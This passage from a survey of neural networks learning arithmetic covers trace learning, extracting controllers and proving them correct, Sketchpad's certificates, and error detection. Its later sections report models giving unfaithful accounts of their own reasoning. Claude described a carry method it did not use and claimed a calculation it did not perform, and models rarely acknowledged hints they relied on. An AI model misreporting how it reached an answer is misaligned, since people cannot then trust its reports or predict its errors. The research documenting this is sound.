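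The usual proof constructs a function that defeats any given learner. The function starts with the value 0 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Always 0" is a computable function, so the learner must eventually predict another 0. At that point the function's value is 1. It then returns to 0s until the learner again predicts a 0, where its value is again 1. The resulting function is computable, because we can run the learner to find out where the 1s go, but the learner never stops making wrong predictions.

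Traces avoid this barrier. According to Papazov and colleagues, *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), by two of the same researchers, proves that a learner can identify any computable function in the limit from traces. When every action is visible, the only unknown is a finite machine, and a learner can go through all finite machines in order and discard those that don't fit. But this takes time and memory exponential in the size of the machine. The same work proves that no algorithm can learn every such machine if both the number and the length of the traces grow only polynomially with the machine's size.

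So the theory doesn't explain why gradient training succeeds with 25 traces. Gold's theorem also doesn't show that arithmetic requires traces, because it is about learning all computable functions. Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out learning one particular method of addition from answers alone.

### Wrong rules that fit every trace

Traces of short problems don't determine the rule either. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller with 14 states that counts the digits of the first number as it reads them and stops if it reaches a fourth digit. It takes the same actions as the expert on every sum of two binary numbers with up to three digits. On 1111 + 1, it stops after four steps without solving the problem, while the expert writes 10000. A similar controller for multiplication, with 38 states against the expert's 32, matches every trace in which the first number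 has up to five digits but stops if it reaches a sixth digit.

Training could have found rules like these. In one set of experiments, the binary-addition controllers had 22 or 33 dimensions, enough to represent the 14-state rule, yet five of the six passed the tests at 5,000 digits. The result for multiplication was the same. Gradient training seems more likely to find rules that keep working on longer inputs, at least with this design and starting point. A bias towards simpler rules might explain this, because the wrong rules need extra states to count digits, but Papazov and colleagues don't claim that training always finds the simplest rule.

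A longer test would catch both of these controllers, so it would be useful to know how long a test has to be. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute this for every pair of controllers. Suppose one could. Take any computer program, and build two controllers that simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. They act identically unless the program finishes within that time, in which case their last actions differ. If the program finishes after a million steps, the controllers first disagree on inputs of a million symbols, and if it never finishes, they always agree. Testing them up to the computed length would then reveal whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. (Yang and colleagues' result on C-RASP programs is similar.)

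For the same reason, Papazov and colleagues relied on random tests in an earlier paper (2025). But the theorem rules out only a general method, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular controller is correct.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

A trained controller is already a finite machine because its numbers have limited precision, but with 11 numbers of 32 bits each, it has about 10^106 possible states. To get a machine small enough to analyse, Papazov and colleagues ran each controller on sample problems and recorded its hidden vectors. They merged vectors closer together than a chosen distance into a single state. If the same state and symbol could lead to several different states, they merged those too. If the vectors in one state led to different actions, they halved the distance and started again.

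They also trained a second version of the controller, whose matrices contain probabilities. Extra training pushed nearly all the probability onto one option in each case, and the most likely options then defined the machine directly. This version was harder to train and failed to fit even small sets of decimal examples.

The two methods produced eight machines that are provably equivalent to the experts. Five came from grouping vectors and three from the probabilities. Two of the eight are for a controller that can simulate any Turing machine described on its grid. The table covers the four arithmetic machines that came from grouping vectors.

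| Task | Expert's states | Extracted machine's states | Phases in the proof | Transitions to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 27 | 50 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 59 | 266 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 67 | 130 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 207 | 1,509 |

Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "walk left with a 1" or "pass on a carry", and assigns states of the extracted machine to each phase. A program checks that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching phases. The rest of the proof shows that the phases cover every possible run. For addition, it also shows that after k digits the grid holds the first number plus the last k digits of the second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them.

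These proofs show that the extracted machines are exact for numbers of every length. They apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions. The first method assumes that no future run would add to or change the extracted machine. The samples support this better for binary addition, where the machine stopped changing after 4 of 100 runs, than for decimal multiplication, where it was still changing until run 1,870 of 2,000. The numbers in these samples had at most ten digits for addition and five for multiplication, so they can't show whether the hidden vectors drift during very long runs.

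The second method needs a limit on how far the hidden vector can stray from a single state. The probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, but small deviations could build up over an unlimited number of steps. The networks' success over tens of millions of steps makes both assumptions plausible but does not prove them.

### Sketchpad's 2,446 views

Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, avoids extraction by giving the network no memory between steps. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that can also read images, plus a small set of extra trained parameters. The system draws the problem on a sheet and shows the model three cells at a time. In a single pass, the model reads the cells and outputs the result of one step, such as a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code, which Mohsenvand calls the runtime, writes these outputs on the sheet and chooses the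 next three cells.

Every digit has one fixed image, which avoids the problem that Cai and colleagues foresaw with handwriting and allows every possible input view to be listed. For example, in an addition problem, the carry cell is blank or 1 and each of the two digit cells is blank or 0 to 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views.

| Operation | What the model reads | Views | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
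| Column addition | Carry and two digits | 242 | 3.02 |
| Long multiplication (five operations) | Mostly two digits and a carry | 1,553 | 6.52 |
| Subtraction | Borrow and two digits | 242 | 8.19 |
| Estimating a digit of a quotient | Two digits of the remainder and one of the divisor | 400 | 4.61 |
| Lowering an estimate by 1 | The estimate | 9 | 10.09 |

The model passed on all 2,446 views when it ran in a web browser on a laptop, scoring the correct output above every other each time. The full check took 3.5 minutes. The smallest margin was for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry. Before the extra training, the model passed on only 12 of the views.

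A model can also do division, a harder task, while reading only a few digits at a time. In 4,100 ÷ 59, the first step is finding how many times 59 goes into 410. The model reads only the leading digits, 4, 1 and 5, and estimates 41 ÷ 5, or 8. Subtracting 8 × 59 leaves a borrow, which means 8 is too high, so the model lowers it to 7, which is still too high, and then to 6. Before the division starts, the runtime scales both numbers if necessary so that the divisor's first digit is at least 5, which guarantees that an estimate is never more than 2 too high.

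### What the certificate proves

Mohsenvand's first theorem is that if the model gives the right output for every view that can occur, then runs of any length are right. The proof is the induction from the start of this section. If the sheet is right at one step, the view is right, so the output and the next sheet are right too. The converse also holds as long as different outputs always leave different marks on the sheet.

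The second theorem concerns models that can also see their earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a network that passes them all and fails on a longer run. The task is trivial, since the right answer is always the same. The network looks up this answer and gives it a lead of R over the wrong one, but a single attention head adds the following amount to the wrong answer's score:

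4Rk / (S + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is how many of them are inputs to be processed, and S is the weight the head gives the first token. With S = 1,002, this amount is about a third of R at step 100, equals R at step 500 and exceeds it at step 501, where the network goes wrong. For any test we choose, a large enough S postpones the failure beyond it. If the same network has access to only the current step, the amount stays at about 0.01R and the network is exact.

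This shows that passing tests, however long, can't rule out such a flaw in language models with a chain of thought, but not that they contain one. Knowing how a network works internally could still rule it out, because Mohsenvand also proves that the network stays exact if its earlier steps never shift any score by more than half the smallest margin.

The third theorem applies the same limit to numerical error. Different hardware can produce slightly different scores, but with a margin of 3.02, the right output still has the highest score if every score changes by less than 1.51. When Mohsenvand processed views in batches, no score changed by more than 1.09. Other changes to the set-up can alter scores much more, and storing the parameters of a preliminary version in 4 bits turned some margins from +9.4 to −8.9. The certificate therefore holds only for the set-up that Mohsenvand checked.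 On a new graphics processor, the software rechecks only the tenth of the views with the smallest margins unless the user asks for the full check.

The proof assistant Lean has checked all three theorems. They rest on two assumptions that the Lean proofs don't cover: that the runtime presents only listed views, and that its pencil-and-paper methods are correct. The runtime checks every view against the list, and no unlisted view came up in any experiment. The methods are classical and well understood, so an undetected mistake is more likely to be in the code than in the mathematics.

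### Who supplies the algorithm

The obvious objection is that the designers had already solved the problem. Cai and colleagues used examples that name each subprogram and show where the program calls itself. Back de Luca and colleagues used the rules of addition as templates, and Papazov and colleagues took their traces from a hand-written program that carries out the whole method. In Sketchpad, the runtime controls the model's view and the outer loops of division, and a table gives the right output for every view.

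Cai and colleagues accepted part of this and hoped to train later systems with less guidance. Papazov and colleagues reply that people also learn procedures by watching someone work, as students do when they see a teacher write on a blackboard but can't see what the teacher is thinking. In their 2025 paper, they made a similar objection to the scratchpads of Hou and colleagues, arguing that because these include the machine's internal states, the transformer only has to memorize a given algorithm.

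Their reply is convincing about what the controller has to store. The extracted machines have more states than the experts and organize them differently, so the networks evidently didn't copy the experts' internal design. The reply is less convincing about the method of addition, because the traces show every move, so the controller never has to find its own method.

Mohsenvand accepts the runtime in order to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on which inputs were tested. The runtime writes the digits of a result only by copying them, and in multiplication the model's output determines the next operation. But the model trained on all 2,446 views, so it never had to handle an unfamiliar one, and an ordinary lookup table could do the same job. Sketchpad is therefore strong evidence that a language model can carry out an algorithm exactly, but very little evidence that it can learn one from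 examples. The controllers trained on 25 short traces are much better evidence of learning, although the unconditional proof covers only the machines extracted from the controllers.

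## What arithmetic errors say about trusting a model's reasoning

Proofs of exactness so far cover small systems that do arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable proof for the large commercial models that people ask for legal analysis, medical advice or mathematics. Some researchers treat those models' arithmetic errors as a warning about the rest of their reasoning. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

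1. Language models compute arithmetic inexactly, although its rules are simple and easy to illustrate.
2. The same kind of machinery, trained in the same way, produces their other reasoning.
3. We therefore can't assume that their other reasoning is correct.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that the other reasoning is usually wrong, only that we need separate evidence that it is right.

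### From long sums to other reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, drew a much stronger conclusion. Marcus discussed MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters whose developers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT at the time, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus argued that the model was generalizing by similarity to its training examples and would never arrive at the rule, and that we should therefore never trust language models on their own. (Marcus allowed that a hybrid system might work.)

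The "never" is harder to defend now. Networks have learned to add every possible pair of numbers correctly modulo 59, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 120 products in Mohsenvand's test. But it got 3 of the 40 longest sums wrong, so the first premise still holds, strictly speaking.

Bie and colleagues argue more carefully. They think tools or targeted training could probably fix addition, but they worry that current models have weaknesses nobody can fully anticipate. They doubt that fixing each weakness after it is found will ever produce a reliable general-purpose system. We can safely assume that a person who proves theorems can add, because people learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, but we can't assume the same of a language model. Arithmetic errors are at least easy to spot, while similar errors in other work may be hard to describe or even notice. György and colleagues share the concern,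 so they want developers to aim for exactness in all deductive reasoning.

The second premise is the weaker one. Some causes of arithmetic errors are specific to numbers, such as tokens that group digits differently in the two numbers being added. One wrong digit also makes a whole sum wrong, whereas a legal argument with one bad step may have other steps that support the same conclusion. The premise is more convincing for long proofs and programs, where each step depends on earlier ones and any step can fail.

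### Human slips, tools and proof checkers

People who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums, so a model's mistakes don't necessarily show that it hasn't learned the rule. This is a reasonable argument for GPT-6.1 Sol, which made about one error every 8,700 columns, but a weak one for Mistral 7B. Mistral's errors on three-digit sums clustered where the tens digits summed to 9, as we'd expect from a model that relies on an incomplete rule. Even a model that knows the rule may not be reliable enough to go unchecked, just as accountants who know how to add still have someone check the books.

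Another reply is that a model that writes out its steps or runs code is a different system from one that gives only an answer. Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone, but many people use models in these other ways, with very different error rates. This is a good reason not to apply one system's score to another. The argument is weaker outside arithmetic, because most legal and medical questions have no equivalent of a calculator.

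AI systems can produce long, correct arguments even if they make mistakes in long sums. In 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Bie and colleagues note that mathematicians use AI systems to solve open problems. Yet frontier models from the same two companies got many long sums wrong in Bie and colleagues' tests.

Some AI systems write proofs that software can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, used the proof checker Lean for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. But they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a mistake in a definition could turn the result into a correct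 proof of a different theorem. Lean also doesn't check anything outside the formal proof. It verified Mohsenvand's theorems about Sketchpad, for instance, but not the code that chooses the model's input.

A checked proof is also weak evidence that the same model's unchecked reasoning is reliable. Suppose a model's proof attempts succeed only 1% of the time. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. If it does, the checker will identify that proof and the theorem will be certain, but an unchecked argument of similar difficulty from that model would probably still be wrong.

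### Claude's account of its own addition

A model's explanation of how it got an answer may not match what it computed, which matters when we can't check the answer directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its circuit had instead estimated the size of the sum and, in parallel, worked out the last digit.

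Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. *What Would Falsify It?*, a 2026 paper on self-explanation, points out that a model explains itself in further passes that start from the answer already given, and these passes may not use the process that produced the answer.

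The wrong explanation does no harm here, because both methods give 95, but it would mislead someone who used it to predict Claude's errors. The sum 32 + 45 has no carry to miss, so the school method should rarely be off by 10, whereas a poor estimate combined with the right last digit could easily give 67 or 87 instead of 77.

### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Anthropic found examples of both real and invented steps in Claude's chains of thought. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features represented the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Given a hint about the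 final answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps leading to that answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They cite tests in which researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests may overstate the problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints much more often than earlier models, but cautioned that this doesn't make them highly faithful.

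Barez and colleagues also count Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 as evidence. This account is less relevant than the hint tests because Claude gave it after answering.

A model's written reasoning seems to match its computation more closely when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings to this effect, and others showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Jia and Mu's results are consistent with this. The errors they planted in Gemma 2 9B's working rarely affected its answers to school word problems, but made 22.3% of its answers wrong on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. This measures whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text describes everything that affected it.

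A model can't reliably add two 1,000-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so the steps it writes probably determine its answer. A reader can also check each step without knowing whether the model used it, and if every step is valid, the answer is right. Faithfulness matters more when we want to predict how the model will behave on other problems. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training can make models' descriptions of their own internal mechanisms more accurate.

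### Finding the wrong answers

GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong sums didn't look wrong, but a model's internal activity might reveal its errors. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. At the equals sign, one kind of probe could predict the first digit the model was about to write, and another the correct first digit, each with over 90% accuracy. A disagreement between the two predictions signals an error. They built some error detectors by comparing these predictions and trained others to detect errors directly. Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate on a test set where half the answers were wrong.

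The probes might simply have learned to add, so the researchers tested whether probes could read the original numbers in an early layer. Probes read them with 88–100% accuracy per digit, but could predict the sum well only in much later layers. This suggests that the model itself had computed at least part of the right answer, even when it then wrote a wrong one.

Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on the steps of addition word problems. Correcting the errors was much harder. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the researchers had the model redo each flagged step. With the best prompts, the model corrected only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

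These detectors would be less useful for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of its sums wrong and a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. Out of 10,000 sums, the detector would flag 90 errors and 990 correct answers, so only one flag in twelve would mark a real error. The detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models can't normally see.

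Asking a model to check its own answer has a different weakness. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions to word problems, some with errors. In one type of error, the solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 but concluded that Jane had 13 apples. When each faulty solution was paired with a correct one, Qwen2.5 1.5B judged both correctly in about 60% of pairs, and a version of the model trained for mathematics did so in 99%. When the conclusion repeated the error, giving Jane 16 apples, Qwen2.5 1.5B's score fell to 12%, and all four models had serious difficulty.

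All four models gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sum themselves, so their failures didn't come from an inability to add. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models relied on attention heads that check whether the two stated numbers match. These heads act in the middle layers, before the models have fully computed the correct sum. When the researchers copied information from a late layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B back into an early one, the model became much better at catching repeated errors. Larger models may check more thoroughly, but the result shows why a model could overlook a missed carry when reviewing its work if it has copied the same wrong digit from its working into its answer.

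Stated confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and that needs testing. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If a model gave 99% confidence for each of 40 long sums and got three wrong, the same number as GPT-6.1 Sol, it would almost certainly be overconfident, since a calibrated model would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Calibration isn't enough to find the errors, though. A model that gave 92.5% confidence for all 40 sums would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which three to check. The probe results suggest that a model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that its answer doesn't. Claude's account of its addition is a reason not to assume that a model's statements about itself draw on such information.

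### Choosing a check for the error

A check is useful only if it can detect the errors a model is likely to make. Casting out nines is an old check that compares remainders after division by 9. A number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. In 4,827 + 3,176, the two numbers leave remainders 3 and 8, which add up to 11, so the answer should leave remainder 2, as the correct answer, 8,003, does.

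A similar check uses the remainder after dividing by 11. To find it, we alternately add and subtract the digits, starting from the units. For 8,003 this gives 3 − 0 + 0 − 8 = −5, and adding 11 gives a remainder of 6. The table shows the results of both checks on six wrong answers.

| Answer | Error | Remainder with 9 (should be 2) | Remainder with 11 (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,003 | Missed carry | 1, caught | 7, caught |
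| 51,446 | 4,827 shifted by one column | 2, missed | 10, caught |
| 485,876 | 4,827 shifted by two columns | 2, missed | 6, missed |
| 4,830,176 | 4,827 shifted by three columns | 2, missed | 10, caught |
| 8,030 | Two digits swapped | 2, missed | 0, caught |
| 803 | A zero dropped | 2, missed | 0, caught |

A single digit that is off by one changes the answer by a power of 10. Every power of 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, so casting out nines always catches this error. Shifting a number B by s columns adds (10^s − 1) × B to the answer. Since 10^s − 1 is a row of 9s, the remainder doesn't change and casting out nines never catches the error.

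Even powers of 10 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and odd powers leave 10, which is equivalent to −1. The check therefore misses any shift by an even number of columns, but it catches any shift by an odd number of columns unless the shifted number is divisible by 11. One of Bie and colleagues' examples of misalignment, 555,555 + 123,456, includes such an exception. The first number is 11 × 50,505, so neither check would catch a one-column shift of it. Division by 11 would catch the same shift of the second number.

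Most of the tested models tended to shift numbers by one or three columns, so dividing by 11 is clearly the better check for them. It also catches any single digit that is off by one. Dividing by 17 is harder by hand but better still, because it catches every shift of up to 15 columns unless the shifted number is divisible by 17.

These guarantees apply only to pure shifts, because a misaligned answer may also contain other errors that could change the remainder. Recomputing the sum is simpler when software is available, but the same reasoning applies to work that is harder to repeat. For example, Mohsenvand's algebra system checks an expanded expression by setting x to 1. The coefficients of (x + 2)^5 are 1, 10, 40, 80, 80 and 32, which add up to 243, or (1 + 2)^5. The check catches any single wrong coefficient, but it would miss errors that cancel, such as 41 in place of 40 and 79 in place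 of one of the 80s.

### Whether it counts as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some of these mechanisms amount to a form of understanding, which they describe as grasping how things are connected. A network that learns modular addition replaces a store of separate facts with a single principle that produces all of them, as well as sums it has never seen. They call this principled understanding. They accept that it is "crystallized", meaning fixed once training ends, and that language models have more difficulty discovering new principles as they work.

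Marcus sets a higher standard, requiring a complete, abstract and reliable representation of the operation. A network that correctly adds every pair of numbers modulo 59 arguably meets this standard within its small range, but a language model that gets some long sums wrong doesn't. The standard seems too strict as a test of understanding, since people who understand multiplication often get 47,323 × 19,223 wrong on paper. Exactness isn't enough for understanding either, since a pocket calculator multiplies correctly and hardly anyone would say it understands multiplication.

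Beckmann and Queloz are closer to Marcus on trust. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. These range from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general principles, so good performance doesn't show which mechanism produced an answer. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and looking for a few principles that explain many facts.

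Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit in a model that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content could overwhelm it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. Finding a correct circuit in a model therefore doesn't establish that the circuit decides the model's answers.
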